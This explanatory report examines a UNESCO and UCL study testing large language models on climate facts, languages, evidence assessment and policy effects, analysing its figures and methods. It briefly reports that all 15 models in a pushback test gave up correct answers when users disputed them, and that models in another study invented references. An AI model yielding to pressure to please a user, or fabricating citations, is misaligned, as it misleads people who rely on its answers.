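# How UNESCO and UCL Tested AI Models on Climate Information, and What They Found

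## The study, its authors and the models it tested

*Can We Trust AI on Climate?* is a report on how well artificial intelligence answers questions about climate change. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published it on 16 November 2026 with researchers at University College London (UCL). The researchers tested up to 33 large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in words. Companies build chatbots on these models, and people increasingly ask chatbots about the climate.

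The tests covered climate facts, the weighing of evidence, the effects of climate policies, performance in 13 languages, and how models respond when a user disputes a correct answer. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a story from the UN's own news service, reports that the best models answered most textbook-style questions correctly but were weaker at judging evidence. On questions about how two climate policies combine, the models on average did no better than random guessing. When researchers disputed the models' correct answers, all 15 models in that test gave way.

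This account is based on public statements and press coverage, not on the full report. The articles are less independent than their number suggests, so the same figure appearing in five outlets mostly shows that they copied it correctly. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, wrote for an Irish technology site, and Poosuwan (2026) wrote in Thai for the news site ThaiPublica, yet both quote the same two researchers in the same words and give the figures in nearly the same order. They probably worked from one press statement. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, links to a separate statement from UCL.

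### Who made the report

Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that UNESCO's partner was the UNESCO Chair in Artificial Intelligence at UCL. A UNESCO Chair is a university research and teaching programme that carries the agency's name by agreement, so the two institutions already had a formal tie. UCL seems to have done most of the scientific work. Heath writes that UCL researchers led the study and UNESCO published it, and Poosuwan credits the pushback test to UCL researchers.

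Journalists name two people as lead author. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) names Leona Verdadero, a programme specialist in UNESCO's section for digital policies. InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a story in Ukrainian, names Ivana Drobnjak, a UCL professor. Kitson also names a senior author, Maria Perez-Ortiz of UCL Computer Science. In the sciences, the senior author is usually the person who supervised the research.

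Poosuwan also gives the report's subtitle: "Why it seeks to please the user, and fails on complex reasoning and multilingualism". Parts of that verdict are harsher than the results. "Fails" is a strong word for the multilingual results, where average accuracy ranged from 88.6% in English down to 78.3% in Swahili, although a gap of that size matters to people who speak Swahili.

### Why UNESCO published it at COP31

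UNESCO and UCL presented the report at COP31, the 31st United Nations climate conference, which met in Antalya, Türkiye, until 20 November. The report is a UNESCO contribution to the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change, which UNESCO chairs with the UN and Brazil. The UN uses "information integrity" to mean, roughly, whether people can find accurate information and have good reason to trust it.

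Three days earlier, at the same conference, the initiative had issued its Priorities for Action on AI and Climate Information Integrity. According to Global Issues' *COP31* (2026), the initiative calls on AI companies to assess how their systems affect climate information, publish their findings, and disclose their energy use and their carbon, water and land footprints. It also calls on governments to include information integrity in their AI strategies and climate plans. The co-chairs cited a warning from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, that "producing fluent text is easier than producing factual text". The priorities build on the Belém Declaration on Information Integrity on Climate Change, from the previous year's conference in Brazil.

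UNESCO helped to ask companies for tests of their models on climate information, then published such a test itself the following week. The timing makes sense, but it also gives UNESCO an interest in results that make the request look urgent. That is a reason to consider the percentages separately from the advice that accompanies them, though hardly a reason to distrust the percentages, which a university team calculated. Verdadero told UN News that an AI model should not be anyone's primary source of information. According to Global Issues, the authors also call on technology companies to invest more in local datasets and multilingual development. Both recommendations may well be right, but an accuracy score alone can't establish either. The first also depends on how good people's other sources are, and the second on what the investment would achieve.

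### What the researchers asked the models

The team used nine climate and environmental datasets. Each is a fixed collection of questions or claims with answers attached, which lets researchers compare many models on the same items. Kitson reports that two of the nine were made for this study. The other seven presumably existed already. UN News and the press do not name any of the datasets.

Datasets of this kind are easy to find. *MMClima* (2026), which introduces a dataset of more than 104,000 climate questions and answers, lists older ones such as Climate-FEVER, a 2020 set of 1,535 items sourced from Wikipedia. It is unknown whether UNESCO and UCL used either. A dataset's age matters because developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which may include a published test and its answers, in which case a model can score well from memory. A team can avoid this problem by writing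 its own questions, at least until those appear online.

The reported question count for the policy test is 656. The researchers checked the models' answers against En-ROADS, a global energy and climate simulator in which a user sets policies and technologies and sees the effect on emissions, energy systems and future warming. Kitson attaches the 656 questions to the result on combined policies, while Das gives 656 as the number of climate policy questions, so it is unclear how many concerned a single policy and how many concerned a pair. The journalists also don't say whether these questions make up one of the two new datasets, though it would be reasonable to guess that they do.

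The table sets out the tests as the public accounts describe them.

| Test | Models | Task | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Not stated (at most 33) | Answer textbook-style questions on climate science | Not stated |
| Open-ended explanations | Not stated | Explain climate science in free text | None; climate scientists judged the texts |
| Languages | 5 | Answer questions in 13 languages | Not stated |
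| Evidence assessment | 33 | Decide whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim | Not stated |
| Single policies | Not stated (at most 33) | Predict the effect of one measure, such as a coal tax, on global temperature by 2100 | En-ROADS |
| Interaction questions | Not stated (at most 33) | Say whether two policies together achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects | En-ROADS |
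| Pushback | 15 | Keep a right answer while the user disputes it | The right answer that the model first gave |

The blank in the first row causes some confusion in the coverage. Several outlets repeat that models get 90% of climate questions right. Kitson gives that figure for neutral questions, which give no hint of the asker's opinion, and then describes the 15 models in the pushback test. So the 90% may well be those 15 models' accuracy before the researchers argued with them. The range of 88 to 96% that Heath reports "depending on the test" seems to be a different measurement, taken over several sets of factual questions.

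Of the 13 languages, Global Issues names eight: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Swahili.

### Which models they tested

UN News and the newspapers call the 33 models "leading" but do not give their names, developers or version numbers. This is the largest gap in the public record of the study, because readers cannot check whether the chatbot they use was among those that did badly.

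It also leaves open how the group divides between flagship and open-weight models. A flagship is a developer's most capable generally available model at the time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, anyone can download and run. A developer can replace a flagship that gives way too easily, and most users will have the new version within weeks, but people can keep running copies of an open-weight model whatever the developer does next. A group of 33 probably reaches well beyond the biggest companies' flagships to smaller, older or open-weight systems, but that is an inference from the number alone.

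It is also uncertain whether the models were current in November 2026, since the journalists give no dates for the tests. Some delay was almost inevitable. The team had to build two datasets, prepare questions in 13 languages, hold long arguments with 15 models and have climate scientists read the open-ended answers, and then a UN publication had to be written and edited. Developers release new models several times a year, so "leading" most likely means leading when the tests began, and some of the 33 had probably been replaced by the time Verdadero spoke in Antalya. Only a new test could show whether a newer model would do better or worse.

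The chatbots people use also differ from the models underneath them. They often have web search and standing instructions from the company that runs them, and either could change an answer about the climate. It is unclear from the coverage whether the researchers allowed the models to search the web.

The published figures cover different subsets of the models tested. The ranges of 88 to 96% for factual questions and 71 to 77% for evidence are for the best models, as Global Issues and InternetUA both specify. The 33.8% on interaction questions is an average over all the models in that test. Part of the steep decline across the three figures therefore comes from switching from the best models to the average. Heath presents the first two ranges as the performance of AI models in general, which overstates how well the weaker ones did. The language figures are also averages, over only five models,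 so one unusually weak model could lower them noticeably.

### How answers become a score

Tests with an answer key all work in basically the same way. The researchers ask a model a question and compare its reply with the key, the set of answers the test counts as correct. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's reply matches the key. A model that matches the key on 180 of 200 questions has an accuracy of 90%.

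Checking a model's answer against the correct one is easy when the model has to pick from a list. When it answers in its own words, a person or another program must judge whether the reply means the same as the correct answer, and may judge wrongly. A model may also give different answers when asked the same question again, because most models choose their words partly at random. Careful testers ask more than once or switch the randomness off. The public accounts of the study do not cover either issue.

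The accuracy scores are only as reliable as the answer key used to grade them. Scientists settled long ago that carbon dioxide is the main driver of present climate change, so a model that answers otherwise is wrong. The key for the policy questions comes from En-ROADS, so a high score on them means agreement with one simulator about the year 2100, which nobody can yet check against measured temperatures. The open-ended explanations had no key. According to Heath, climate scientists judged them comparable to PhD-level work, but that judgment measures something other than accuracy and depends on who the judges were.

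Differences between two accuracies are measured in percentage points. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 57%, it has dropped by 33 percentage points. In the example of 200 questions, the number of right answers falls from 180 to 114, a loss of more than a third. Both descriptions are correct, but newspapers sometimes confuse them. Das reports a fall of 31 to 35 percentage points for the pushback test.

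The last term is chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing. It is 50% for questions with two equally likely options and 33.3% for those with three. Interaction questions have three options (more, less or the same), so guessing on 656 of them would produce about 219 correct answers. The models' average of 33.8% would come to about 222. An accuracy of 75% is a modest result on questions with two options, and a better one on questions with three or four.

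## Answering factual questions, in English and other languages

A textbook-style question asks for a fact that climate scientists agree on and that a student could look up. The press coverage doesn't quote any of the questions that UNESCO and UCL used, but an invented example is "Does the ocean absorb about 10%, 50% or 90% of the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap?" The answer is about 90%. To get it right, a model has to recognise what the question is about and recall the fact, but it doesn't have to work anything out.

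The models did well on these questions, with the best ones answering between 88% and 96% correctly. Heath adds that the score depended on the test. The top scores were probably about 88% on the hardest set of factual questions and about 96% on the easiest. A model with 88% accuracy makes six mistakes in 50 questions, three times as many as a model with 96% accuracy.

Some of those mistakes may come from flaws in the test. Large question sets usually contain a few questions with a wrong answer in the key, or with two defensible answers, and a model that knows the science loses marks on them. These questions make up a larger share of a high-scoring model's errors. If 2% of the answers in a key were wrong, they could account for half the errors of a model that scored 96%.

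Kitson also describes the questions as neutral, whereas people's questions about the climate often contain a mistake. Someone who asks why volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than humans do needs to hear that they don't. *EcoEval*, a benchmark by Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes for comparing how models handle climate change, includes correcting the user as part of giving correct information. A high score on neutral questions is good evidence that a model has the facts, but weaker evidence that it would use them to correct a false assumption in a question.

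### Three figures near 90%

The best models' 88 to 96% is easy to confuse with the 88.6% average in English from the language test, or with the 90% in many news stories. The 90% may be the models' starting accuracy in the pushback test. But it could also be the 88.6% rounded, since Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) gives it as "about 90 per cent" for questions in English. Poosuwan omits both the "about" and the language, presenting a rough figure for English as an exact one for climate questions in general.

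All three results suggest that models get roughly nine in ten climate facts right. Comparing scores from different tests is riskier. The best models' 96% is almost 18 percentage points above the 78.3% average for Swahili, but within the language test the gap between English and Swahili is 10.3 points.

The English average is also near the bottom of the best models' range. This may be because the five models were not all among the best or because the language test had harder questions, and the published averages are consistent with both explanations.

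### How experts grade an explanation

The climate scientists judged the free-text explanations comparable to PhD-level work. This is the study's most favorable result for the models and one of the hardest to interpret.

A written explanation can go wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer. It may miss the main point even if every sentence is true, or sound more certain than the science allows. Graders therefore have to decide which qualities to assess, and a text can be strong on one and weak on another.

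Researchers at Google and the University of Zurich made an early attempt to grade climate explanations systematically in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer et al., 2024). They collected answers from seven models to 300 questions in September and October 2023. They took 100 questions from popular Google searches and 100 from a list of climate myths on the website Skeptical Science. GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, wrote the other 100 from Wikipedia articles. A typical question was "Are we heading towards an ice age?" The models had to reply in three or four sentences.

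Three people who had relevant education and had passed an admission test then rated each answer on eight qualities. Four concerned presentation: style, clarity, correct language and tone. The other four concerned content: accuracy, specificity, completeness, and whether the answer conveyed how sure scientists are.

The models' answers were rated higher for writing than for content. In a follow-up that November, GPT-4's average rating was 4.43 for correct language and 4.34 for clarity, but 3.77 for accuracy and only 2.72 for completeness. The four-sentence limit made complete answers difficult, but Bulian and colleagues thought it did not fully explain the low ratings, because the models also used the space badly. The gap was widest for ChatGPT-3.5, which had the best ratings of the seven models for style, clarity and correct language but ranked between fourth and last on the four content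 qualities.

The ratings also depended partly on the instructions the model received. When the team described the eight qualities to GPT-4 in advance, its accuracy rose from 3.77 to 3.92 and its completeness from 2.72 to 2.97, while its clarity fell from 4.34 to 4.24.

The team gave raters short critiques of each answer, written by GPT-4. Critiques of an answer's content quoted passages from Wikipedia. The raters noticed more problems with this help, so educated people had been missing some when they read fluent answers on their own. The critiques also influenced the raters in other ways, which the team left as an open question.

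Newer models replaced those seven long ago, so their ratings don't show what a model can do in 2026, but the method is still useful for thinking about the PhD comparison. "Comparable to PhD-level work" is a single verdict that may mix judgments of content and prose. The judges in the UNESCO and UCL study were climate scientists, who would presumably catch errors that Bulian's raters missed. But the coverage doesn't give the number of judges or identify the models whose texts they read. It is also unclear whether the judges knew a model had written the texts, or whether they had real doctoral students' answers for comparison. A blind comparison with such answers would be strong evidence, much stronger than a general impression.

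Even so, the result is believable. Established climate science fills textbooks, encyclopedias and long reports by international panels, so a model has plenty of good explanations to learn from. The verdict describes the level of the writing, not the number of mistakes, which people with PhDs also make. According to Kitson, Perez-Ortiz, the study's senior author, cautioned that the models' skill at explaining science could create a misleading impression of what else they can do.

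### Results in 13 languages

Global Issues gives the five models' average accuracy in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Swahili, and InternetUA reports that accuracy was above 88% in each of Spanish, French and Portuguese. The table's last two columns are calculated from the accuracy figures.

| Language | Average accuracy | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers compared with English |
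|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6% | 114 | 1 |
| Spanish, French, Portuguese | Above 88% | Fewer than 120 | About the same |
| Hindi, Bengali | 83.6% | 164 | 1.4 times as many |
| Urdu | 81.4% | 186 | 1.6 times as many |
| Swahili | 78.3% | 217 | 1.9 times as many |

Accuracy falls from 88.6% in English to 78.3% in Swahili, so the share of wrong answers nearly doubles, from 11.4% to 21.7%. That is about one wrong answer in every nine questions in English, and more than one in five in Swahili. For a person who has to act on the answers, the error rate is more useful than the accuracy figures, which make the difference look modest.

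If the questions had fixed options, correct guesses would hide part of the gap between English and Swahili. Suppose a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing, and guesses the rest with a chance *c* of being right. Its accuracy *a* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so *k* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). With four options per question, *c* is 25%, and *k* would be 84.8% in English and 71.1% in Swahili. With two options, *k* would be 77.2% and 56.6%. In both cases, the gap in *k* is wider than the gap in accuracy. These figures are illustrations, because the format of the questions is not public and models rarely guess as evenly as the formula assumes.

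Verdadero told UN News that two people could put the same question to the same model in different languages and get "totally different responses". The models' average error rates were 11.4% in English and 21.7% in Swahili. If the questions were the same in both languages, the models were right in one language and wrong in the other on between 10.3% of them (if every question missed in English was also missed in Swahili) and 33.1% (if no question was missed in both). They were right in both languages on at least two-thirds of the questions, so Verdadero's description is fair for a sizeable minority of questions but not for most.

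One weak model could account for much of the gap. If four of the models lost 5 points in Swahili and the fifth lost 31.5, the average loss would be 10.3. A Swahili speaker could then avoid the fifth model and use one of the others, which would be nearly as good as in English. If all five lost about 10 points, switching models would not help. The coverage gives only the averages, not the individual scores that would show which is the case.

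It also does not give the number of questions per language. If there were 200 per language, chance could easily produce the 2.2-point difference between Hindi and Urdu, but would be unlikely to produce the 10.3-point difference between English and Swahili. The main result is probably reliable, but the exact order of the South Asian languages may not be.

All 13 languages are widely spoken, according to Heath. Swahili, which had the lowest published average at 78.3%, has well over 100 million speakers, radio and newspapers in several countries, and its own Wikipedia. Thousands of languages have far fewer speakers and much less media, and models would probably do worse in most of them.

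Verdadero pointed out that speakers of the lower-scoring languages live mainly in South Asia and East Africa, which are very exposed to climate change. Many people there read English and can ask their questions in it. Those who can't often have less schooling and may have fewer other places to check an answer.

### Why accuracy fell in some languages

UNESCO and UCL attribute the gap to the text that models learn from. Poosuwan says that a multilingual model's answer depends on the amount and quality of training text in the language of the answer, and that the model does not reason first and then translate. Kitson says, more cautiously, that such models do not necessarily reason in one language and then translate.

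The careful version fits the results better. Swahili makes up a tiny fraction of the text on the web and English a very large one, yet accuracy was only about 10 points lower in Swahili. If a model had to learn climate science separately in every language, its Swahili score would surely be much lower. It must carry over much of what it learned from English and other large languages, though not all of it.

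Poosuwan also writes that errors are more common in languages with fewer users. That can't be right as stated, because Hindi has far more speakers than French or Portuguese and scored lower than both. An unfamiliar script doesn't explain the lower scores well either, because Swahili had the lowest score and uses the Latin alphabet, as English does. Heath and InternetUA link the lower scores to the amount of text available online, which fits all the published averages.

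Translation is another possible cause. Researchers who build a test in many languages usually write the questions in one language and translate them into the others. If a translation is poor, a model can correctly answer the question it was given and still be marked wrong. In Swahili, for example, *hali ya hewa* means weather, but people also use it for climate. The technical word for climate is *tabianchi*. If a translator used *hali ya hewa* for both, a question about the difference between weather and climate would make no sense.

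None of the journalists reports who or what translated the questions, or whether native speakers checked the translations. This is a serious omission for a finding about language. If the models answered in their own words, a person or a program also had to grade the Swahili replies, and a grader with weak Swahili would add errors.

By a rough calculation, about 12% of the Swahili questions would have to be badly translated for translation errors to explain the whole gap with English. This assumes that the models always get those questions wrong. If they could still guess the expected answer a quarter of the time, the figure would be 16%. For Hindi and Bengali, the same assumptions give about 6% and 8%. Unchecked machine translation of technical questions might conceivably produce that many faulty questions. If native speakers had reviewed the translations, there should be fewer, and most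 of the gap would be due to the models.

The order of the languages doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Translation software is also trained on existing text, so it tends to be worse in languages that have less of it. If software translated the questions, either poor translations or poor knowledge would put Swahili below Hindi and Hindi below Spanish.

Differences in training text probably explain most of the gap. This explanation fits how models learn, whereas blaming translation would mean assuming that a university team missed bad Swahili in one question out of eight. Faulty translations could still account for a few points, which would be a large part of the 5-point gap between English and both Hindi and Bengali.

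The researchers could easily check whether the questions or the models are at fault. They could ask Swahili-speaking scientists to read the questions that all five models answered correctly in English but wrongly in Swahili. If the questions make sense, the models are at fault. They could also have each model translate the Swahili questions into English before answering. If accuracy then rose to nearly 88.6%, the questions must have been sound, and the models must have had the knowledge but failed to use it in Swahili. If accuracy stayed near 78%, either the questions were faulty or the models had misread them, and the scientists' review would show which.

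## Judging whether evidence supports a climate claim

Evidence assessment means deciding whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. The answer doesn't depend only on whether the claim is true, so a model that has learned that a claim is false may still misjudge whether a particular passage refutes it.

Suppose the claim is "The Greenland ice sheet is losing ice" and the passage is "The Greenland ice sheet covers about four-fifths of the island and is more than three kilometres thick in places." Both are true, but the passage gives the ice sheet's size but no information about whether it is growing or shrinking, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim. A model that relies on its training data instead of the passage will probably choose "supports", which is wrong.

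Researchers try to prevent this with instructions. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested three small open-weight models on scientific claims, with instructions to use only the supplied evidence, not outside knowledge, and to watch for units, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately". The press coverage doesn't quote the prompt that UNESCO and UCL used, so it is unclear whether their models had such instructions.

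### A score without a chance level

The strongest models in the UNESCO and UCL study judged 71 to 77% of the items correctly, compared with 88 to 96% on factual questions. Global Issues and Heath both describe a choice between two answers, support and contradiction, but neither lists the answer options. Many datasets of this kind have a third option for evidence that is not enough to decide either way, and a journalist could easily have left it out.

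The score is hard to interpret without the number of answer options, which determines the score expected from guessing. The table uses the same correction for guessing as in the language test.

| Answer options | Chance level | Share judged without guessing, if accuracy is 71% | Share judged without guessing, if accuracy is 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
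| 4 | 25% | 61.3% | 69.3% |

The best models would have had to guess on about half of the items if there were two options, or about a third if there were four.

### How researchers build a claim-checking dataset

CLIMATE-FEVER illustrates how such datasets are built, though UNESCO and UCL may not have used it. Researchers often use it for this task. *Climate-Eval* (2025), for instance, includes it in a benchmark of 13 climate datasets.

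For *CLIMATE-FEVER* (2020), Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues collected more than 3,000 claims from the web, half from scientifically informed sources and half from sceptics and deniers. Climate scientists then voted on which claims were clear, complete and possible to investigate, which left 1,535. For each claim, a program picked the five Wikipedia sentences that seemed most relevant, producing 7,675 claim-sentence pairs.

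Human annotators labelled each pair "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". Each pair received the majority label, or "not enough information" if there was a tie. The team then derived a label for the whole claim from its five pairs. If some sentences supported the claim and none refuted it, the label was "supports", and the reverse gave "refutes". A claim with both kinds of sentence became "disputed", and a claim with neither became "not enough information".

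One dataset can therefore produce a test with three options (for pairs), four (for claims) or two. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) kept only the "supports" and "refutes" labels, which left 907 claims. In the original data, 655 claims are labeled "supports" and 253 "refutes", so a model that always answered "supports" would score about 72%. If UNESCO and UCL used a test like that, a score of 71 to 77% would show almost no skill. On the version with four labels, the same model would score only 43%.

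A newer dataset, ClimateCheck, pairs claims from social media with abstracts, the short summaries that open scientific papers. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) reports that five annotators worked through 958 claims and 4,927 pairs, using the same three labels as the CLIMATE-FEVER pairs. Comparing posts with abstracts is closer to what a careful fact-checker does, and it is harder because the two often have few words in common.

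### How often people disagree

A score also depends on how much people agree about the right answers. Diggelmann and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed among annotators and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if they had labelled at random. Full agreement gives 1 and random labelling gives about 0. The average was 0.334, so the annotators disagreed about two-thirds as much as they would have if they had labelled at random. A common minimum for this kind of work is 0.667.

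Agreement between labellers varied widely across the ten batches of pairs, from 0.091 to 0.522. In six of the batches, exactly two people labelled each pair, and by the published figures they disagreed on about 44% of them. Each of these disagreements was a tie, so the pair went into the answer key as "not enough information", even where one person had chosen "supports" and the other "refutes".

Some of the disputed items are ambiguous. One claim says that a complete melting of Greenland's ice would raise sea levels by six metres, while the Wikipedia sentences give about seven. The "supports" label is sensible, but a strict reader could object to the number. Other labels look doubtful. The answer key lists a poll of the American public as evidence against the claim that the 97% consensus on human-caused warming "has been disproven", although that consensus is among scientists.

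Disagreement of this kind limits the score any model can reach. Suppose competent readers would split evenly between two labels on 40% of the items, and the answer key uses one of the two more or less by luck. A model with perfect judgment would match the key on the other 60% and on half of the contested items, for a total of 80%. A model could score higher only by learning the annotators' habits.

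ClimateCheck has much better agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 between annotators on the training portion of the dataset. Kappa also corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Given how common each label is, a kappa of 0.73 means two annotators would choose the same label for roughly 83% of the pairs.

### How models do on other climate tests

Abu Ahmad and colleagues ran a public contest on ClimateCheck in January and February 2026. The best entry in claim verification used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with no extra training for the task. It matched the answer key on 74.4% of the scored pairs. That is in the middle of the range UNESCO and UCL found, so their result looks ordinary for this kind of task, at least if their task had three options.

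A common mistake in the contest was to label an abstract as supporting a claim when it didn't. The best entry labelled 27% of the "not enough information" pairs as "supports", as in the Greenland example. Another team's system did so for 48% of them, and also labelled 39% of the refuting abstracts as "supports". "Refutes" was generally the hardest label for the systems, especially for claims that climate science is unreliable. Abu Ahmad and colleagues point out that scientific abstracts are an awkward way to answer such claims, because the people who make them don't trust that kind of source.

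Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested whether evidence affects a model's accuracy. They ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 55 ClimateCheck claims under three conditions. Its accuracy was 70.9% with passages chosen by human annotators, 69.1% (one fewer right answer) with no evidence, and 60.0% with passages found by a simple search program.

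The model did almost as well without reading the evidence, so a high score on ClimateCheck is poor proof that a model can weigh evidence. This may be partly because the wording of a claim hints at its label. A basic program trained on labelled examples matched 60% of the ClimateCheck labels from the wording of the claims alone, against 35% for random guessing. If the UNESCO and UCL test contained similar hints, some of the 71 to 77% came from recall or from the phrasing of the claims. Running the test without the evidence would show how much, but the coverage doesn't mention such a run.

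The same model did better on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims from general fact-checking websites. Given the annotators' evidence, it scored 87.3%, even though that dataset has four labels. Both samples are small, so the 16-point difference is a rough estimate. It still suggests that something specific to the climate dataset makes it difficult, because a model that was generally bad at reading evidence should have done badly on both.

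Other researchers have tested whether models can sort climate misinformation by type, a task that doesn't require weighing evidence. Science News' *Spotting climate misinformation with AI requires expertly trained models* reports on a study by Erik Nisbet of Northwestern University and colleagues, who used about 28,900 paragraphs from climate-sceptic websites. The models assigned each paragraph to one of five themes, such as "climate impacts are not bad". Nisbet's team gave an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo, extra training on about 26,000 of the paragraphs and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.84 out of 1, ahead of the general-purpose GPT-4o (0.75) and GPT-4 (0.74). Models from Meta and Mistral scored no more than 0.28, though the team lacked the computing power to run those companies' larger models.

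An older model with special training beat newer ones without it. The expert examples may have taught it about climate misinformation, but there is another possible explanation. After comparing models on 29 climate datasets in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek (2025) suspected that extra training sometimes helps because the model learns the annotators' errors and biases along with the task.

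### Weaker reasoning or noisier labels

The best models scored 17 to 19 percentage points lower on judging evidence than on facts. Global Issues takes the drop as a sign that models do worse when a task requires more reasoning. The drop could also come from the answer key, since people disagree far more about whether a sentence "supports" a claim than about whether the ocean absorbs heat.

Calamai and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by reading 503 errors that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made across their datasets. The model was plainly wrong in 44.6% of cases and the answer key was plainly wrong in 16.6%. In the remaining 38.8%, more than one label could fit or the right one was unclear. Usmanova and colleagues used two AI models to judge 40 errors from four datasets, two of them about climate, and classed 38% as debatable or mistakes in the answer key. The two models agreed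 with each other only moderately, so the human check by Calamai and colleagues deserves more weight, although it covered many tasks besides evidence assessment.

These shares allow a rough estimate for the UNESCO and UCL test. If 38–55% of the best models' errors were really problems with the answer key, counting those answers as correct would raise the scores from 71–77% to 82–90%. That would close at least half of the gap with the factual questions. The estimate favors the models because it counts every debatable answer as right and ignores cases where a model matched a wrong label. It also leaves the factual scores uncorrected, though those tests have some bad labels too.

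Label problems are unlikely to explain all the models' errors. One contest system read 39% of the refuting abstracts as support, which usually isn't a matter of opinion, though confusing weak evidence with support may be. On CLIMATE-FEVER, Usmanova and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B answered "refutes" for more than 85% of the claims, when fewer than 20% had that label. Bad labelling can't plausibly account for a gap that large. These models are older or smaller than the best of 2026. The top ClimateCheck entry is a better guide, but its 74% is still below the 83% at which two human annotators would agree.

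*CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in a different kind of test. It had leading models answer real users' climate questions and graded the answers against criteria from climate scientists. The answers often showed PhD-level understanding, but the supporting evidence varied in quality, and the models invented a substantial share of their references. Citing evidence is a different skill from judging it, but the result makes it more plausible that a model can know the science well and still handle evidence badly.

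Some errors fit neither explanation. *Listen to the Context* (2025) reports a test on the 3,348 CLIMATE-FEVER pairs on which all annotators agreed, a restriction that should remove most of the doubtful labels. An automated checker built on a language model still scored just 67.1%. It was right on 99.7% of the pairs where the evidence did not support the claim, but on only 20.6% of those where it did. The checker required the evidence to state the claim outright. In one case, it rejected a passage about harm to "many species" as support for a claim about polar bears, though the annotators had accepted it. The checker's reading is defensible, and telling it how strict to be in a single sentence might have changed the score a great deal.

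The choice of dataset therefore matters more here than in the factual test. If UNESCO and UCL used labels as contested as CLIMATE-FEVER's, 77% may be close to the best score anyone could get, and the ranking of the 33 models would also be doubtful. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that correcting labels and removing ambiguous items can significantly change which models rank highest. If trained experts wrote the labels and largely agreed on them, most of the 23 to 29% shortfall would come from the models' own mistakes.

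## Predicting the effects of climate policies

UNESCO and UCL asked the models 656 questions about the effects of climate policies and took the correct answers from the simulator En-ROADS. Unlike the evidence questions, these did not include the relevant text. To work out how a coal tax would change global temperature by 2100, for example, a model has to estimate how power companies would respond, how much less carbon dioxide they would emit, and how much warming that would prevent.

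### How En-ROADS arrives at a temperature

En-ROADS is short for Energy Rapid Overview and Decision Support. Climate Interactive, a US non-profit, developed it with the MIT Sloan School of Management and the modelling company Ventana Systems. It runs in a web browser, where the user moves sliders for a carbon price, a tax on coal, subsidies for renewable energy, energy efficiency and other measures. The results appear in more than 100 graphs, according to Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS User Guide*.

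Climate Interactive's *The Science Behind Our Simulators* explains how the simulator starts with real data for 1990, such as a world population of 5.3 billion, and calculates the state of the world every 45 days until 2100. It has 18 linked submodels. One follows power plants and other energy equipment from investment and construction to retirement, so a coal tax can deter new coal plants quickly, but many existing ones will still run for years. Some changes reinforce themselves. For example, each doubling of renewable capacity lowers its cost by 20%, which encourages people to build more.

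The climate chapter of Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Technical Reference* covers the later steps. Oceans, plants and soils absorb part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, while the rest stays in the air and traps heat. The simulator tracks the heat in the land, the surface ocean and the deep ocean, adding the heat that greenhouse gases trap and subtracting the heat that escapes to space. From these totals it calculates the temperatures of the land and the ocean surface, then averages them, weighted by area.

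Warming depends on the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration. At the default settings, a doubling of the concentration eventually causes 3°C of warming, so

*T* = 3 × ln(*C*/*C*₀) / ln 2

where *C* is the concentration and *C*₀ is its level before industrialisation, about 280 parts per million (ppm). At 420 ppm the formula gives about 1.8°C, and at 560 ppm it gives 3°C. The simulator's figure for 2100 differs from this because it includes other gases and because the deep ocean warms slowly.

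The effect of a policy is the difference between two simulator runs, one with the policy and one without. In an example from the Philippine broadcaster GMA Network, the world was heading for 3.3°C of warming under existing policies. Taxes on coal, oil, gas and bioenergy lowered this to 3.1°C, and adding subsidies for renewables lowered it to 3.0°C. Climate Interactive updates the simulator almost every month, so the same settings may give slightly different temperatures today. Anyone checking the UNESCO and UCL answer key would need to know which version the researchers used, and the press coverage doesn't give it.

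### Single policies

The best results on questions about a single policy, such as a coal tax, reached 94.5%, according to InternetUA. That is as good as the best models' scores on textbook facts.

How impressive the models' result is depends on the answer options, which InternetUA doesn't list. The models may only have had to predict whether a policy would raise or lower the temperature. That would be easy, because people propose climate policies to lower it. If 90% of the measures in the test did so, a model that answered "lower" every time would score 90%. The remaining questions might concern changes that raise emissions, such as faster economic growth.

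The task would be much harder if the models had to estimate the size of the effect, even in broad bands. They would then have to distinguish measures that make a large difference from popular ones that hardly matter. A score of 94.5% on that version would show real knowledge of climate policy, or at least of how the En-ROADS simulator represents it.

The coverage gives only the best result for questions about single policies and only the average for questions about interactions between policies. The real gap is therefore probably smaller than 61 points, though it is unlikely to be small.

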